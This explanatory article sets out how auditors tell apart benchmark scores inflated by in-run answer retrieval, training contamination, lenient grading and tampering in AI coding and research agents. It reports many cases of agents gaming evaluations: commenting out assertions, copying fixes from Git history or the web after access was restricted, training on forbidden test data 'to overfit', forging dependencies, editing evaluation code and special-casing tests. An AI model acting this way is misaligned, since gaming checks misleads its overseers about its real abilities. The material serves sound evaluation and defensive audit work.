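# Telling shortcut exploitation from training contamination when AI agent scores are too high

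## Three causes of an overstated score and what each one predicts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, usually a command line and often web access, to work through a task in many steps without a person steering it. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each one. The score is the share of tasks that pass their check. Developers and outside evaluators use these scores to track what models can do and to decide where to rely on them.

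A score overstates ability when an agent passes tasks it could not have solved from the materials supplied. The agent may have looked up the answer while working, the model may have memorized it during training, or the check may have accepted work that does not do the job. An auditor has to know which of these happened because fixing one does not fix the others. For example, blocking web access will not help if the model memorized the answer, and a check that accepts broken code will still accept it on a new set of problems.

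### One SWE-bench task

Much of the evidence on overstated scores comes from coding benchmarks modeled on *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

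One of them concerns sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as an example of a fair one. According to the issue text, a function named kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because a line of code uses a variable before it has a value. The agent receives this text and a copy of the repository at an old commit, its state just before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check whether it succeeded. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a proper fix; here the new test checks that kernS turns the string into the expression 2*x/(x-1). Others already passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.

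Each task also has a reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers wrote, which passes the hidden tests by construction. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists both the patch and the tests as held by the evaluator and withheld from the model.

Two features of this design cause most of the trouble. First, the answer to every task is already public when the agent starts, and it is short. On average, the reference patch changes 33 lines in a code base of 438,000. Copying the change takes almost no skill, while finding the right place and working out the change can take a lot. Second, the tests only sample behaviour. A patch that special-cased the one string in the kernS test, and left the bug in place for every other input, would pass. OpenAI's annotators gave the test a perfect mark, but they were judging whether it would reject valid solutions,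 not whether it would accept invalid ones.

In 2023 the first of these features did less harm than it does now. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files in a single prompt, and the model returned a patch. It had no shell or browser, so it could reproduce an answer from its training data but could not search for one. Agents with a command line can do that too.

### Where the unearned credit comes from

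Auditors can classify a case by where and when the agent got the decisive information. In derivation, which is what the benchmark's builders want to reward, the agent works out the answer during the run from materials it was meant to use. For example, an agent derives the fix if it opens the kernS function, finds the path on which the variable never gets a value, and repairs it. What counts as intended material depends on the task. Some issue reports include a suggested repair, which an earlier group of researchers called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree, arguing that real bug reports often contain such suggestions. Their view seems right for an audit, because an agent that uses the hint has an easier task but is still doing what it was asked to do.

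Training contamination means that test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, so the information was in its weights before the run began. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the training data of models trained on internet text probably included the SWE-bench tasks, because the tasks come from public repositories. Recall means producing the answer, or a decisive detail of it, from training memory. A contaminated model does not necessarily do this in a given run, since it can still derive the answer.

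In shortcut exploitation, the agent uses something in the run's environment to get credit in a way the test's designers did not intend to reward. In coding tests, the most common form is in-run retrieval, where the agent finds the existing answer on the web, in the repository's history or in a stray file. Shortcut exploitation also includes deliberate tampering with the scoring, such as rewriting the tests or the evaluation code, which doesn't require the agent to remember or find an answer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports an automated tool, BenchJack, that looks for such weaknesses in agent benchmarks and builds working exploits "without contamination".

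Lenient grading occurs when the grader gives credit to work that does not meet the task's requirements. An agent can benefit from this even while trying its best to do the task properly.

Tampering and lenient grading are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses one category, "grader gaming", for every case in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made an assertion (a built-in check in the code) fail. It commented out the assertion, and the hidden tests passed. In another, GPT-4o had to break a server through one specific vulnerability. It sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system counted this as a success because it only checked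 whether the server was down. Neither model altered the grader, so both cases are lenient grading. They are also shortcuts if the agent did these things in place of the task. The agent's motive matters more for judging the agent than for correcting the score, since the fix in both cases is a better check.

Some tasks are almost impossible to solve by derivation, so a pass on one suggests that the agent got the answer another way. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a parameter named `copy` has no effect and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording, including two version numbers, the developers agreed on in a discussion that the agent cannot see. OpenAI rightly cites the task as unfair to good solutions. But an agent that passes is very unlikely to have guessed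 the wording, so it must have got it from its weights or from a lookup, though the pass doesn't show which.

### Other names for the same things

Authors use "contamination" for both of those routes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the maker of the coding tool Cursor, uses "runtime contamination" for agents that fetch the published fix. Under the test, this is in-run retrieval, whatever the weights contain, because the information entered during the run, from the web or the repository. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for the same thing, explicitly distinguishes it from contamination of training data, and notes that it can happen on tasks newer than the model. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, calls it "solution leakage", which is easily confused with the phrase that Brand and Denain reject for hints in the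 issue text. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, counts 49 of 339 runs as "contaminated", meaning that the agent retrieved the original solution, mostly through the version-control system Git.

The term "search-time contamination" applies to research agents, which answer questions by browsing. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels of increasing severity. At the first, search results contain addresses that point to the benchmark. At the second, the agent opens a page with the wording or source of the question but not the answer. At the third, the page contains both question and answer. Only the third is plainly in-run retrieval as defined here. The milder levels show that the agent came near the answer, which is weaker evidence of an overstated score than it may seem. On MedMCQA,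 a set of medical exam questions, the study's main agent was right 84% of the time when the search had only returned suspicious addresses, 62% when it had found the question without the answer, and 98% after it had opened a page with the answer. The questions in the 62% group may have been harder, but the result is a reason not to assume that every contact with the benchmark earned the agent undeserved credit.

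*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also sorts contamination by the point at which information about the test reaches the model. The routes are training examples that share an origin with test examples, near-duplicates of test examples, and repeated queries to the same evaluator. Repeated queries can contaminate a score even when no test item enters the training data.

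### PostTrainBench, where both labels fit

Any set of terms for these causes is hardest to apply when the agent's task is to train another model. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent web access and ten hours on one high-end GPU to train a small untuned language model to do well on a target benchmark. It uses four small models and seven targets, which include HumanEval (short Python exercises), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BFCL (calls to software functions). The agent may not train on the target's test data, alter the evaluation script or substitute a different model. Another language model reads the code from each run, and any run it flags gets the untrained small model's score.

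Agents broke the rule on test data in several ways. In the audit of the later agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which also had the highest average score, drew 12 flags in 84 runs, 8 of them on HumanEval. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training script and changed only the endings of the function names. It also trained on a public data set that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which is much harder to spot and may not have been deliberate. The flag count is approximate. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can err in both directions, and they instructed it to treat unclear overlap as forbidden.

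Rank and colleagues classify all this as reward hacking, their broad term for raising the score by means other than improving the model. Another reader might well call it training on the test set, the textbook form of contamination. Where and when the test data entered depends on whose score is in question. The agent got the data from its environment during its run and gained credit by a forbidden route, which is shortcut exploitation. The small model got the same data through training, before anyone tested it, which is training contamination. An auditor would look for the agent's misconduct in its run record, the full log of messages, commands and outputs. Testing the small model on new problems of the same kind would expose its inflated score.

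None of this requires intent, and an honest mistake inflates the score as much as deliberate cheating does. The BFCL data set labels its evaluation items "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used them to train three of the four small models, apparently because it didn't notice what they were. Two other cases involve the scoring itself. In an early version of the experiment, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex tool modified the evaluation framework to raise its scores. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro changed the declared type of its trained model so that the evaluation script would apply a different prompt format, then reported this in its final message. Both count as tampering, though they differ greatly in seriousness.

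### The order of the questions

An auditor with a suspicious score can ask three things about each credited task, and there are reasons to ask them in this order.

1. Was the credited work correct?
2. If so, did the agent find the answer during the run?
3. If not, did the model already hold the answer in its weights?

The auditor checks correctness first because an incorrect patch deserves no credit, whatever its source. If the patch is wrong, the auditor then determines whether the agent interfered with the scoring or the grader passed bad work without interference. A correct patch can still have an overstated score, because the agent may have copied it.

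The auditor reads the run record next because it can hold direct evidence, such as a line showing that the agent printed the published fix before typing it in. Recall leaves no such line, so auditors diagnose it partly by exclusion and need separate tests for it. Running those tests before reading the record can mislead them. For example, a model may be able to reproduce a reference patch from memory but have downloaded it in the run under audit. An auditor who began with the memory test would blame the training data and recommend new problems, and an agent with web access might then download the answers to those.

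### What each cause predicts

Besides reading the record, an auditor can change the test conditions and see how the score changes. A sealed run repeats the original test, called the open run, without access to the web or to repository history that may contain the answer. Fresh tasks are those whose problem and solution first became public after the model's training data ended. Stricter grading means checking the same submissions with more demanding tests or human review. The table gives the prediction for a score with only one source of credit, though real scores usually have more than one.

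| Source of credit | Run record | Score in a sealed run | Score on fresh tasks | Score under stricter grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The agent reads code, reproduces the bug and reaches a fix that follows from what it read | Holds, if the task needs no outside sources | Holds, if the tasks are equally hard | Holds, if the new checks demand only what the task demands |
| In-run retrieval | A command or page returns the answer before the agent writes it | Falls | Holds, while the fix is public and within reach | Holds |
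| Recall | No lookup; sometimes a detail that appears nowhere in the materials | Holds | Falls | Holds, if the model reproduces the whole fix |
| Lenient grading | Ordinary work that stops short of the task | Holds | Holds, under the same kind of grader | Falls |
| Tampering | Changes to tests, scoring code or settings | Holds, unless the trick itself needs the web | Holds, while the same weakness remains | Falls only if the new check is beyond the agent's reach |

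Stricter grading is unlikely to expose an agent that retrieved the reference patch. The patch is correct, written by people who knew the code base and approved by its maintainers, so a copy of it will pass almost any further test of correctness. Stricter tests can even favour agents that copy. Brand and Denain point out that new tests which only the reference patch can pass make a task harder, perhaps impossible, for a model that produces its own solution. Under such tests, agents that copied the patch keep their credit while agents that derived their own fixes lose it. A model that recalls the full patch also keeps its credit, but one that recalls only a fragment, such as the wording of the scikit-learn warning, may still fail when a reviewer looks at the rest of its code.

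Sealing can also lower a legitimate score, especially for research agents, whose task is to search. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the main agent scored 41% on MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions, and 28% with search turned off. The detector found pages with the explicit answer for only 23 of the 2,450 questions, or less than 1%. Leaks it missed could explain some of the drop, but most of it probably reflects the loss of legitimate search, and it would be a serious mistake to attribute all of it to contamination. Coding agents rely less on outside reading, but they too may need the web to install software.

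The drop in a sealed run also doesn't equal the share of answers that the agent copied, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix. Jain found that 63% of one model's successful runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix, while sealing lowered its score only from 87% to 73%. An auditor can use the run record to see how the agent got its credit and the sealed run to estimate how much of that credit it could have earned anyway.

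A score based on recall does not change in a sealed run, because the remembered answers are stored in the model's weights. A good sealed score is therefore evidence against retrieval but not against training contamination. The run's log may not reveal recall either, since an agent that remembers the fix can open the right file, make a small correct edit and run the tests, just as a strong engineer might. Only the fresh-task column distinguishes an agent that works out the answer from one that recalls it.

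Lenient grading and tampering look almost alike in the three score columns, so the auditor needs the record to tell them apart. They also call for different kinds of stricter grading. More and better tests are enough to address lenient grading, but they may be useless against tampering, because an agent that has rewritten the evaluation code can make a hundred tests report success as easily as one. Tampering calls for a check that the agent cannot alter. CAISI found several models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that OpenAI screened. These attempts at tampering never raised the models' scores, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

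### Why fresh tasks separate recall from retrieval

Recall and retrieval can produce identical patches, but they have different date limits. A model can only recall a fix that was public before its training data ended, while an agent can retrieve any fix that is public by the day of the run. Fresh tasks come from the period between those two dates, so an agent can retrieve their fixes but the model can't recall them.

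If developers published a bug fix last month and a model's training data ended last year, the model cannot have memorized the fix. An agent that uses this model and submits the fix nearly word for word must have looked it up, unless the fix is so simple that anyone would have written it that way. On tasks older than the training cutoff, an agent can either recall or look up a fix in an open run, but can only recall it in a sealed run. On newer tasks, it can only look up the fix, and only in an open run. Its score in a sealed run on newer tasks therefore comes from solutions it worked out itself and any unearned credit from the grader.

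Jimenez and colleagues suggested in 2023 that evaluators could use issues newer than a model's training data, which was a reasonable way to keep the answers from models without tools. In his talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) describes what happened once agents had tools, on a benchmark that tests about thirty models each month on problems from the month before. His team had reset each repository to its state before the fix, but the later commits were still in the Git history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, listed the full history, found the future patch and copied it. After the team removed the later history, the agent used its web tool to fetch the original issue and the discussion of the fix. When the team restricted that tool, the agent downloaded the discussion from the command line and also read the original tests. The tasks were as new as they could reasonably be, so an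 auditor who took that as proof of a clean score would have missed all of this.

The inference depends on correct dates. SWE-rebench compares the date of each issue and fix with the model's release date and marks results that include older issues. This is conservative, since training data normally ends some time before release. It still cannot rule out contamination, because a fix can resemble an older one in a related project. SWE-rebench also collects its tasks automatically and warns that some may be badly described or unsolvable, so success rates may be lower than on the hand-screened SWE-bench Verified. A model may therefore score worse on the fresh set either because it cannot rely on memorized fixes or because the tasks are worse. To tell these apart, the auditor needs old and fresh tasks of matching difficulty, or a comparison with other models on the same two sets.

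## Checking whether the credited work was correct

A passing grade can be wrong for two reasons unrelated to where the answer came from. The agent may have changed something in its working environment that affects the grading, or the hidden tests may miss part of what the task requires. An auditor therefore grades the patch by itself in a clean copy of the environment, then compares the patch's behavior with the task's requirements.

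If the patch passed in the agent's own environment but fails in the clean environment, the credit depended on changes outside the patch. If it passes in the clean one but breaks a requirement of the task, the tests were too weak, which is lenient grading. If it passes and does what the task asked, the work is correct, and the auditor can then ask how the agent got it.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" when it passes a particular set of tests, and "correct" only when it behaves as intended across the program's whole range of use. Most benchmark scores count plausible patches.

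### Grading the patch alone

An agent works in a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the repository and its supporting software installed. The original SWE-bench Pro grader ran the hidden tests in that same container after the agent stopped. It restored the test files first, but not the installed programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scripted agent can therefore get full credit without fixing anything, by replacing one system program with a fake that always reports success.

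Their revised benchmark grades every submission again, as follows.

1. Save the agent's changes to the repository as a patch.
2. Start a new container from the task's original image and apply the patch there.
3. Restore the test files and run the hidden tests.
4. If this grade differs from the one in the agent's container, grade twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three.

The repeats in step 4 matter because some tests pass or fail at random. An auditor also needs to confirm that the reference patch passes in the clean container and that an empty patch fails. Without both results, the grade can't show whether the agent's work was correct. All 642 tasks in the revised benchmark met both conditions.

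Regrading exposed several forged dependencies. Some agents could not download a software library with the network closed, so they worked outside the patch to fake the library or falsify the records used to verify it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling did it too. All of these submissions passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one.

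A difference between the two grades shows that the credit depended on something outside the patch, but not why the agent put it there. An agent could also get the same pair of grades by installing a real library that its fix needs and forgetting to declare it. The auditor has to look at what changed in the container to tell a forgery from an oversight. Leftover changes can also make an agent lose credit it deserves. In a side experiment that Dan and colleagues graded only in the agents' own containers, 13 runs counted as failures because the grader crashed after the agent rebuilt a component with a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript.

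Regrading in a clean container cannot catch a forgery inside the patch, because the forgery is copied into the new container with the rest of the patch. Dan and colleagues look for these forgeries separately, for example by searching patches for dependencies redirected to files the agent supplied and for large new folders that imitate an outside library. Wu and colleagues describe an older form of the problem, from early experiments in automatic program repair. The program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests. A clean container would not have prevented this, because the patch itself changed the program that ran the tests.

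### Comparing the patch with the task

A patch that passes in a clean container may still be wrong. Dan and colleagues found 34 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose main defect was insufficient tests. In one of them, the agent had to add a cache, but the hidden tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. The project's engineers repaired one of the 34 tasks by adding one check and discarded the other 33 because they had decided not to write new tests.

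One way to find wrong patches is to run the submission and the reference patch on the same inputs and compare the results. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, automated this with a tool called PatchDiff. Two correct fixes may treat an unspecified input differently, so a difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. They inspected 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this sample they estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong and that the evaluated tools' scores were 6.4 points too high on average. The true figures could be much higher, because two thirds of the sample remained undecided.

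*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the task description to define what a patch must do and the reference patch only to check new tests. For each passing submission, an auditing agent builds three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the reference patch and one with neither. It splits the description into requirements and notes which ones the hidden tests cover. Then it writes tests for any requirement that the submission seems to break. A new test counts only if the reference patch passes it and the submission fails it. A second model checks the test against the description, without inferring requirements from the reference patch, and rejects any test that requires something the description does not.

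They applied this to 4,487 passing runs by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. The refutation rate differs widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted runs | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% to 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (original version) | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% to 36.4% |
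| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% to 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% to 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% to 16.5% |

The DeepSWE figure is surprising because its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with real pull requests. Its tasks are also long, so there are more requirements to miss.

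Some of the errors were obvious. One SWE-bench Pro task required a music server to record each album's image files in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but never created the column, so the server could not save what it found. The patch passed because the only graded test checked that a folder scan found cover.jpg. The project's older tests failed on this patch with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark didn't run them.

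Running the project's whole test suite is therefore an easy first check. It is not enough by itself, since 11 of the 22 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu judged incorrect also passed every developer test.

Other cases depend on how the description is interpreted. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add a flag that shows whether a text window is following its newest entries. The description doesn't say what the flag should be when the window is empty and automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false, but all 30 audited submissions set it to true. Yao and colleagues blame the description for cases like this. They count an unstated requirement against a patch only if at least half of the models meet it without being told. This rule is sensible but rough, as they acknowledge, because several models may miss a requirement that is clear enough.

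A reduced version of their audit shows how much this matters. It runs the tests written for a few submissions on all the others. On three of the benchmarks it rejected 1,863 passes, but the full audit agreed with only 49% of those verdicts. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear descriptions. Language models also carried out every step behind the 34.4% figure, which counts a small omission the same as a patch that does nothing useful. It seems best to read the figure as how often a strict reviewer can show that a submission breaks some requirement, not as the share of worthless work.

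### A wrong patch could pass, or did pass

A special-cased patch could pass sympy's kernS test, whether or not any agent has ever submitted one. To find out whether a score is too high, an auditor needs to examine the patches that agents did submit. Reports often present figures on what the tests would accept as if they were figures on what agents submitted.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, provides both kinds. He is mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards and a weak test can reward bad work. He sampled 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose reference patch did not pass. Over three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect patches that the existing tests would accept, using the failure logs from the first round to guide the later ones. Rajan counted a task as "hackable" if at least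 one of the patches passed when he ran it.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave the result as 28.5%, or 14 of 49 tasks. It counted a patch as wrong because the attacking model had set out to write a wrong one. The latest version checks the 25 passing patches against the reference patch and the issue, and finds 7 of them correct. Some have the same changed lines as the reference patch. For three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was correct, which leaves 11 of 49, or 22.4%. Three of those 11 count only because of patches that Rajan calls borderline, so 8 tasks, about 16%, have a clearly wrong patch that passed.

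A stronger attacker raised the rate to 57.8%, so the rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. A low rate may only mean that the attacker gave up early.

Rajan also found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were hackable, even though Dan and colleagues had already discarded 33 tasks for weak tests. The two results are compatible because one of the audits behind those discards compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch without running any code, and the other looked at failed runs, which can't include a wrong patch that passed. Trying to get a wrong patch to pass is a more direct way to find weak tests.

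To see how often agents had actually received credit for incorrect work, Rajan replayed 142 passing runs on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On review, 4 of them (2.8%) were judged to be wrong passes, which does not establish that any of the four agents cheated. On DeepSWE, he reports 12 wrong passes out of 1,344, less than 1%.

Possible false credit is measured as a share of tasks and actual false credit as a share of passing runs, so neither figure can stand in for the other. On SWE-bench Verified, a wrong patch passed the tests on between 22% and 58% of Rajan's sampled tasks, depending on the attacker, while Yao and colleagues refuted only 7.6% of the passing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. Apparently, a capable agent usually solves a task properly even when its tests are weak.

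Measured rates of actual false credit also disagree. Rajan reports under 1% for DeepSWE, while Yao and colleagues report 43.5%. Differences in the sampled runs are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The more likely cause is a difference in what counted as wrong, because Yao and colleagues wrote new tests for each submission and counted any demonstrated breach of a requirement. An auditor who quotes either figure should state the standard used.

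### The 14-point gap

In the June version, Rajan tried to connect weak tests to real scores. For each of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, he compared the pass rate on the 14 flagged tasks with the pass rate on the other 35. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, pass rates averaged 14.14 points higher on the flagged tasks. The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, and he reported a probability below one in a million of getting such a result by chance. He took this as a sign that models do produce wrong patches that pass the tests in practice.

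The number of submissions makes this evidence look much stronger than it is, because all 134 faced the same 49 tasks. Fourteen points on the 14 flagged tasks is about two extra passes, so if about two of those tasks happened to be easy for every model, nearly every submission would show a positive gap. Adding more submissions would narrow the error bars but would not add any tasks.

There are also good reasons to expect the flagged tasks to be easier. Adjusting for a coarse human rating of difficulty removes almost half of the original 25.64-point gap, and a finer rating might well remove more. The flag is partly a measure of ease, because a task could be flagged only if Claude Sonnet 4 wrote something that passed. For three of the 14, it wrote the correct fix. If one model passes a task while trying to fail, other models that are trying to succeed will probably pass it too.

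Rajan largely accepts this in his latest version. When the flags are assigned to tasks at random, the resulting gaps are indistinguishable from the original one, and he concludes that the original gap mostly reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. An audit should therefore not report the 14.14 points as an estimate of inflation.

Even a solid gap would not have shown gaming. Agents could pass weakly tested tasks more often because the tests missed their errors, whether they had aimed at the tests or had attempted the whole task and overlooked a case. Pass rates can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to find the incorrect patches that passed the weak tests and read them.

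### Special-casing and honest mistakes

The clearest sign of deliberate special-casing is code that behaves differently when a test is running. One patch in Rajan's set, for the astronomy library astropy, checks which function called it and changes its behaviour only if the caller is one of two named tests. Another common sign is code that returns a fixed answer instead of computing one. A patch for the web framework Django was meant to pass binary data through unchanged, but it returns the word "memoryview" whatever the data contains. Another Django patch enables a feature only for the module that the test uses. A programmer who wanted the software to work for its users would have no reason to write any of these.

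Output that satisfies a check but has no other use is also strong evidence of a shortcut. In a DeepSWE task on saving snapshots of a program, the tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another. An agent's patch cut the end off the file that had to be smaller, which made it impossible to decompress. According to a comment in the code, the aim was to force the file to be smaller.

Honest mistakes tend to look like an incomplete version of the right idea. The patch may handle the example in the issue but miss similar inputs, or meet all but one of a long list of requirements. In Rajan's set, a borderline patch for astropy accepts version numbers ending in "dev", as the issue asks, but still crashes on one ending in "rc1". The music server without its database column is another example.

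These signs are not conclusive. Every patch in Rajan's set, including those that look like honest mistakes, came from a model that was trying to write wrong code. A fixed value can also have an innocent explanation. In a SWE-bench Pro task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to report how many of a reader's book notes could not be moved because of a conflict, and its patch always reported one. The hidden test contained exactly one conflict, but the task description also included the phrase "one failure", and Yao and colleagues decline to call the fixed value proof of gaming. They rejected the patch because it also failed to move notes that had no conflict.

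Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, require more evidence before accusing an agent. They first ask whether the pass was unearned, and call it a violation only if there is evidence of a specific workaround, of the agent's intent and of an effect on the grade. In one violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of the answer, and the agent made up a constant that produced an output with those six characters and submitted it. In another case, the agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing one. That pass was also unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent was exploiting the grader.

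Intent remains hard to judge even with the full record. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, and agreed on 31. In all eight disagreements, the same author judged the run more harshly.

A patch may contain the name of a hidden test or a value that appears only in the test file. Either detail also matters for the later checks because it points to retrieval or recall, as the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning would.

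## Reading the run record for answers found during the task

Once a patch has proved correct, the auditor searches the run record for signs that the agent copied it. Suspicious lines are common and often harmless, because agents open files for many reasons. Even an agent that opened the answer may have submitted its own work.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HackDetect, a method for judging what a suspicious line in the log implies about the score. It examines finished runs, using the task's specification, the log, the submitted work and the grader's output. A language model makes the main judgments, but it cannot run commands or regrade anything. HackDetect first determines what the task allowed, then selects events to check, and finally tests whether each event connects an exposed answer to the credit the agent received.

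### What the task allowed

The auditor starts with the task's rules, because the same command can be ordinary work in one task and copying in another. In a bug-fixing task, reading the repository's source files is part of the work, but reading a reference patch left in the same container gives the agent the fix it was supposed to write.

Cybersecurity tasks need finer distinctions. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, where the agent must break into a program or crack a cipher to get a secret string called the flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited Cybench runs for the security company Dreadnode. Under their rules, a command that prints the flag file is a legitimate attack if the agent sends it to the target server, but cheating if it runs on the agent's own machine. The agent may search the web for a general technique, but not for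 a published solution to the specific puzzle.

An action can also spoil a measurement without breaking any written rule. If a benchmark gives agents a browser and has no rule about published solutions, an agent is free to look one up, but finding it does not show that the agent can solve the puzzle. Shao and colleagues therefore ask what the task was meant to measure and treat rule-breaking separately. An agent that edits a file outside the permitted area has broken a rule, but its score is misleading only if the edit bypassed the challenge or changed the evaluation.

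### Picking out events to check

The second step reduces the log, which may be several megabytes long, to a list of candidate events. HackDetect keeps any event that might matter and records exactly where it occurred, but does not label it yet.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists behaviours to look for in coding runs. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, reviewed runs by a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks and measured how often each behaviour appeared and how often the runs containing it passed. The pass rate over all runs was 60.0%.

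| Behaviour | What it looks like in the log | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the solution | Downloading the changes in a pull request, or applying a copied patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | Searching the web for the exact issue title, the error message or the pull request that fixed it | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Mining the repository's history | Searching commits, tags or stored objects for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
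| Fitting the visible tests | Code that treats sample inputs or file names from the tests as special cases | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Reasoning about the grader | Deciding what to submit by guessing at hidden tests or at what the grader will replace | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the tests | Weaker assertions, new expected outputs, tests marked to be skipped | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test setup | Edits to test settings, time limits, software versions or the choice of tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

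The first three rows are signs of in-run retrieval. The others concern tampering or fitting a patch to the tests.

Fetching the solution was the only behaviour that went with a clearly higher pass rate. Agents searched the repository's history in a fifth of the runs, and those runs passed slightly less often than average. This makes sense because the team had already removed the later commits, so there was usually no fix to find. An auditor who counted every history search as a stolen answer would have been wrong about most of those runs. But agents may search mainly when they are stuck, so the runs with searches could include more of the hard tasks. A below-average pass rate therefore doesn't prove that searching never helped.

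Some of the signs also have innocent explanations. In the team's example of changing the tests, an agent wrote a new test file for Django, apparently to reproduce the bug, as programmers often do. The file would matter only if it stayed in place and affected the grading.

An auditor working from a list of signs will also miss tricks that involve no lookup. Shao and colleagues built several such cases to test their method. In one, an agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest rewards. The rewards came from a random-number generator, and the agent tried about 200,000 starting values until one reproduced the first round exactly. From then on it could calculate the best option every time, and its score rose from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. The agent never opened a private file, and its code looked like a strong learning algorithm. An auditor can recognize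 this kind of shortcut exploitation only by knowing how the test generates its data.

### Three links from the answer to the score

In the third step, the judging model takes one candidate event at a time and asks three questions about it.

1. Was the answer, or some control over the scoring, within the agent's reach when the task meant the agent to do without it?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the grader give credit for the result?

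HackDetect calls a score misleading because of an agent's shortcut only if all three answers are yes. The judging model must cite the log entry, the lines of the submission and the grading result that support its answers. A separate check rejects any citation to something that isn't there.

One SWE-bench Pro run shows all three links. The agent had to add support for a new kind of import to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task's identifier contained the identifier of the public commit that held the fix, so the agent could look up the fix. The agent downloaded the public repository, searched its history for the commit, and checked out the finished files. Its submitted patch changed exactly those files and passed. In another run, on the automation tool Ansible, someone had left the reference solution and the hidden tests in a readable folder. The agent ran the tests and then confirmed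 that its source files were byte-for-byte identical to the reference versions.

The separate questions also help identify failures the agent didn't cause. On WildClawBench, an agent was supposed to summarize a book chapter but stopped after reading it, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. HackDetect marks this score as misleading but records no use of a shortcut, which makes it a case of lenient grading. An auditor therefore shouldn't read every HackDetect positive as retrieval, or even as a shortcut.

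### Why opening a hidden file is not enough

The second question matters most in practice because access alone is easily mistaken for proof of exploitation. Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 21 hand-labelled runs from MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Some were negative controls, in which the agent had read a file of hidden test data but used none of it in its submission. HackDetect agreed with the human label on all 21 runs and did not flag the controls. By the same reasoning, it does not treat a score as inflated when an agent copies hidden labels into its answer but scores zero.

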